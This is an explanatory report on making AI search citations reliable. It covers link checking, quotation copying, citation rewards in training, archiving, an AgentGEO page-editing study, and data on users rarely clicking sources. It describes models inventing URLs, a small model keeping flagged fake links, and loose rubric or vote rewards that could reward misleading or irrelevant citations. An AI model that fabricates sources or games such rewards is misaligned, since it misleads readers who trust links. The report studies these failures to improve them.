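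Rao and colleagues point out that WebGPT, an early OpenAI research system, could not invent URLs because it collected references only from pages it had visited. They consider returning to this rule one of the two most pressing next steps.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) applies a similar rule to academic papers. A small model reads a passage and has at most five actions to find the paper the passage cites. It must choose a paper that it has retrieved and that appears in Semantic Scholar, a research index, so it can still choose the wrong paper but not one that doesn't exist.

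A stricter version lets the model cite only pages it has opened, so it can't cite a page after seeing only a search snippet. The engine then has to open more pages, and it loses good sources on sites that block it.

### Testing links with urlhealth

A retrieved address may still be dead if the search index is old. Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, a free 83-line program that requests each address and classifies it as live, dead, likely invented or unknown. If the server returns a 404 code, the program applies the same archive test as their survey. It classifies any other failure as unknown.

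They tested it on 435 of the expert-written questions from their survey. Three models answered using web search and could use urlhealth to check their links and replace bad ones. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could search and check in the same turn. Google's developer interface did not allow that, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an answer first and checked it in a second turn.

| Model | Failed links without the tool | Failed links with the tool | Unknown with the tool | Average rounds of correction |
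|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% | 4.1 |

The tool seems to help, but how much is uncertain. The paper's detailed results list 2.4% of GPT-5.1's web addresses as dead or likely invented, four times the 0.6% in its summary. The higher figure covers every address the model proposed, so it may include some that the model dropped before its final answer.

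The comparison with the earlier answers may also be unfair. The figures without the tool may have come from the search tools' records, as they did in the main survey. If so, they include pages the answers never cited, and part of the drop comes from counting fewer, better-chosen pages. GPT-5.1 averaged 46 addresses per question in the survey and 11 in this experiment.

The unknown group is large because of paywalls, timeouts and blocks on automated readers. In the browser test of 600 unclear addresses from the main survey, 32% led to a readable page, 57% to a block or paywall, and 11% to a dead end. If 11% of the unknown links in the new answers were also dead, they would add about two percentage points to the failure rates of GPT-5.1 and Claude and one point to Gemini's. All three rates would then be above 1%.

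A developer therefore has to decide what to do with links that the program can't classify. Removing them all would cut links to many papers on academic publishers' sites, while keeping them all would leave some dead links in the answer.

The remedy also depends on the model acting on the results. In an earlier trial with GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, 7.5% of the links in the final answers still failed. The model ran the checks but kept generating addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 48 that were probably invented remained, some after as many as 14 rounds. Ordinary software could delete failed links without relying on the model, but the claims beside them would then need another source.

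A working link may still not support its claim. urlhealth does not compare the page with the sentence that cites it, and in Onweller and colleagues' tests of commercial models, about 98% of links worked but only 55% passed the fact check. If a model replaces a dead link with a live page on the same subject without reading it closely, an unsupported claim could become harder to spot, because the reader no longer sees a broken link. The experiment did not test how often this happened.

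### Quotations copied by software

When a model retypes a quotation, it can change a word or a number. Software can prevent this by copying the words from the stored page after the model points to a passage. Anthropic's citation feature does this for documents that developers supply.

A copied quotation also helps the reader find other errors. If an answer gives 34% as the share of adults in Port Ellery who cycle to work every week, but the quotation below it reads "34% cycled to work at least once a month", the reader can see the mistake without opening the link. This works only if the excerpt is long enough to include "at least once a month".

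An exact quotation doesn't always support the claim it accompanies. Rao and colleagues describe GopherCite, a 2022 system trained to answer with word-for-word quotations from documents. On a set of real search questions, 80% of its answers were both plausible and supported by the quotation. The other 20% were implausible, unsupported or both.

### Checking and revising the finished answer

A system can check each claim against its source after the model has written the answer. Software can search the source for the claim's numbers and compare the words around them, while an LLM judge assesses whether the page supports the rest of the claim. Both make mistakes, and the judge adds computing time. An AI Overview with 13 claims and eight cited pages, roughly the average in Xu and colleagues' data, needs 104 comparisons if the judge tests every claim against every page, but far fewer if it tests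 each claim only against its own link.

When a claim fails, the system can correct it, find another source or delete it. It is safer to check the claim against the cited source before looking for another one. If the answer gives the weekly cycling rate as 34% and the cited survey says 19%, the system can then correct the figure. If it looks for another source first, it may keep the 34% and attach the bicycle shop's page.

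RARR, a 2022 system that Rao and colleagues discuss, searches the web for evidence and rewrites the parts of an answer that the evidence doesn't support. Such a system can repair a false sentence only if it can find and read good evidence.

### Rewarding models for good citations

Instructions alone don't make models cite reliably, according to the studies that Rao and colleagues reviewed. Training can help even small models. In one of those studies, from 2024, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on examples with a citation for each sentence. Its citation F1 score was 72.0, compared with 65.6 for the much larger GPT-4o.

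More recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Khan and Bhuyan found, however, that agents scored only on whether their answers were correct cited no more faithfully than the model they started from.

*DR Tulu* (2025) describes a two-part score for research agents. The first part is the share of cited identifiers that match a stored passage, which discourages invented sources. For the second, an LLM judge rates each claim's support as 1, 0.5 or 0. A claim without a citation gets 0 if it needs one and 1 if it doesn't. An answer with one fully supported claim, one partly supported claim and one that lacks a necessary citation would therefore average 0.5 for recall. The system combines recall with precision, so it doesn't reward adding links everywhere.

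Training with the half mark could reward a model for citation errors that mislead readers. For example, a judge might give 0.5 to the weekly 34% because the survey has the right city and number. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses an even looser test for precision. Its judge accepts a passage if it supports "some key points" of a statement and rejects it if the two are almost unrelated. A model trained on this test alone could get full marks for citing pages on the right subject with the wrong details.

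*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that rewarding citations improves research agents. It combines a reward for correct answers with one for reasoning that cites its evidence and connects it. Agents trained this way consistently did better on several search benchmarks than agents rewarded only for the answer, and they took fewer shortcuts. But such benchmarks usually score the final answer, so the result doesn't show how many more links would support the sentences that cite them.

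### Saving the page as the model read it

An accurate citation can still fail later if the owner of the cited page changes or deletes it. Rao and colleagues cite a 2014 study of legal citations, which found that more than 70% of the URLs in the *Harvard Law Review* and half of those in US Supreme Court opinions no longer led to the original material. The study proposed Perma.cc, a service that keeps a permanent copy of a cited page.

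An answer engine could store the text that the model received, with the date, and link to both that copy and the live page. Readers and auditors could then tell whether the model had misread the page or accurately reported an old or scrambled version.

Publishers' objections to archiving cited pages would probably be a bigger problem than storage. Many publishers already block the Wayback Machine because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from it, and they would have more reason to object if an AI company published the copies itself. Saving only the cited passage would copy less of their text but could leave out a heading needed to understand a figure.

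### Repairing web pages so that engines cite them

Another kind of repair changes the web page instead of the answer. AgentGEO, a system Tian and colleagues described in March 2026, edits pages that engines find but do not cite. This mainly helps publishers, who want visitors, rather than readers who want to check a claim.

AgentGEO works in a loop:

1. It puts a question to a simulated answer engine and checks whether the engine cites the page.
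2. If not, it compares the page with the highest-ranked page that the engine did cite and diagnoses the difference.
3. It chooses an editing tool, such as one that repairs the page's code, moves an important passage up or adds missing details.
4. It edits a temporary copy and asks the question again. If the edit fails, it records the attempt and tries another.
5. It merges the successful edits for several questions into one new version of the page.

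The researchers tested this on 204 pages, using 20 questions to edit each page and 40 others to test it. When the model cited as it wrote, the share of questions for which it cited the page rose from 57% to 80%. When it selected its evidence first, the share rose from 60% to 70%. AgentGEO changed about 5% of the text, compared with 25% for earlier methods.

The gain was smaller on a commercial product, ChatGPT running GPT-5 mini, which cited 39% of the original pages and 48% of the edited ones over 160 questions. The researchers had told it to fetch the pages, so this doesn't show whether its search would have found them. Some pages were never cited, even after editing. For a question about the best online machine-learning courses, the simulated engine kept citing Coursera, a large course provider, instead of a university's edited page.

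Readers benefit when a repair lets an engine read a good page it couldn't read before. But citing a page more often doesn't necessarily make the citations better. With GPT-4.1 as the engine's model, citation precision was 82.3% before the edits and 82.9% after.

The edits could also add false information. AgentGEO expanded the university's page with course descriptions, prerequisites and learning outcomes. The researchers measured how much of the original text each page kept, which doesn't show whether the additions were true. If a tool invents a prerequisite and an engine cites the page for it, the page will support the claim even though the claim is false.

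### How often readers open the links

The cheapest approach for a company is to show the links and let readers check them. The Decoder reports that, in a legal dispute over false claims in AI Overviews, Google has argued that people can verify the sources themselves.

Users rarely click the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Users clicked a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

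The 1% figure is probably somewhat too low. The researchers counted clicks only on the first three sources, and they collected the overviews by repeating the searches in April, so some links may have changed. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same data, adds that on a phone the sources may stay hidden until the user expands the overview. Many searches need no checking. But even if the true figure were several times higher, most overviews would go unchecked.

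People report checking much more often than this. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* surveyed six countries in 2025 and found that a third of people who see AI search answers say they consistently click through to the sources, while 28% say they rarely or never do. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports a UK survey for a publishers' trade body in which 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link, compared with 34% for AI Overviews. About a third of users felt no need to click if they completely trusted the source, so a respected name beside a claim may discourage checking.

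In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 4% of all respondents often or always click from chatbots to news sources. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* sets this figure beside the 44% of chatbot users who trust AI news, so it is easy to misread as a share of chatbot users too. The figure is low largely because most respondents don't use chatbots for news, as the researcher Amy Ross Arguedas explains in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026). Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% say they often or always click through, according to Press Gazette.

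The gap between 42% and 1% has several causes. The surveys ask people about their habits, while Pew counted individual visits, and news readers may be more careful than someone looking up a recipe. People also misremember or exaggerate. Even when asked to judge an answer, most people don't open its sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students assessed the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. They clicked about 12% of the time with ChatGPT, the highest rate of the nine.

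Experts often fail to check citations too. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 39 of 94 researchers said they copied reference details into their papers without checking them. Of 30 peer reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly.

### Trust in links that nobody checks

In an experiment with 4,927 US adults, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that links increased people's trust in an AI answer and their willingness to share it, and that it made no difference whether the links were valid. Participants read text from AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, some with links and others without. For those who saw links, the researchers randomly varied whether the links were valid or were broken or made up.

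A smaller experiment found that citations raised people's trust in a chatbot's answers, but random citations raised it less than relevant ones. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated its answers, which came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw random links taken from other people's questions. Participants checked citations, by holding the mouse over a marker to see the address, in only 9.8% of the cited answers.

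The paper's abstract claims that even random citations increased trust, but the detailed results don't clearly show this. When people checked the random links, they rated the answers 7.55 out of 10, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. The paper gives no direct comparison for random links that people didn't check.

Votes from real users show the same pattern as the larger experiment. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed a service where people compare two AI answers and choose the better one. In a sample of about 800 conversations, answers with more citations tended to win, whether the citations were supporting (coefficient 0.285) or irrelevant (0.273). These are only correlations, and they may partly reflect length, since longer answers also tend to win and have room for more citations of both kinds. Still, a company that trained its model on such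 votes could reward irrelevant citations.

### Deleting a claim or keeping it

When a system finds a weakly supported claim, it has to determine whether deleting it would help the reader. Suppose an engine writes 100 claims, of which 10 lack support, and its checker catches 80% of those but also rejects 10% of the supported ones. Deleting everything the checker rejects lowers the share of unsupported claims from 10% to about 2%, but it removes nine supported claims along with eight unsupported ones.

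As models improve, the checker deletes more supported claims for each unsupported one. If only two of the 100 claims lacked support, the ratio would be about six to one. A developer would then need a more accurate checker, or a second check before deleting anything.

Unsupported claims can also be true and useful. Agnoli and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of supported statements in a health overview and the quality of its medical advice. Deleting every unsupported statement would make such an overview easier to verify but might remove a correct warning, so it would be better to look for a reliable source first.

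Another option is to keep the claim and label it, as Asta does when it marks a statement as coming from the model's memory. But when Li and Aral coloured parts of an answer to show how confident the model was, people trusted the whole answer less, even when the colours showed high confidence. A company that wants people to like its product therefore has a reason to leave out such labels.

Users' preference for long answers adds to that pressure, but in the Search Arena votes it was less than half as strong for factual lookups as it was overall. An engine could therefore give only statistics that its sources support without disappointing many people who ask for a single figure. If a user asked how many adults in Port Ellery cycle to work every week, the engine could give the monthly figure from the survey summary, link to it, and add that it had found no reliable weekly figure.
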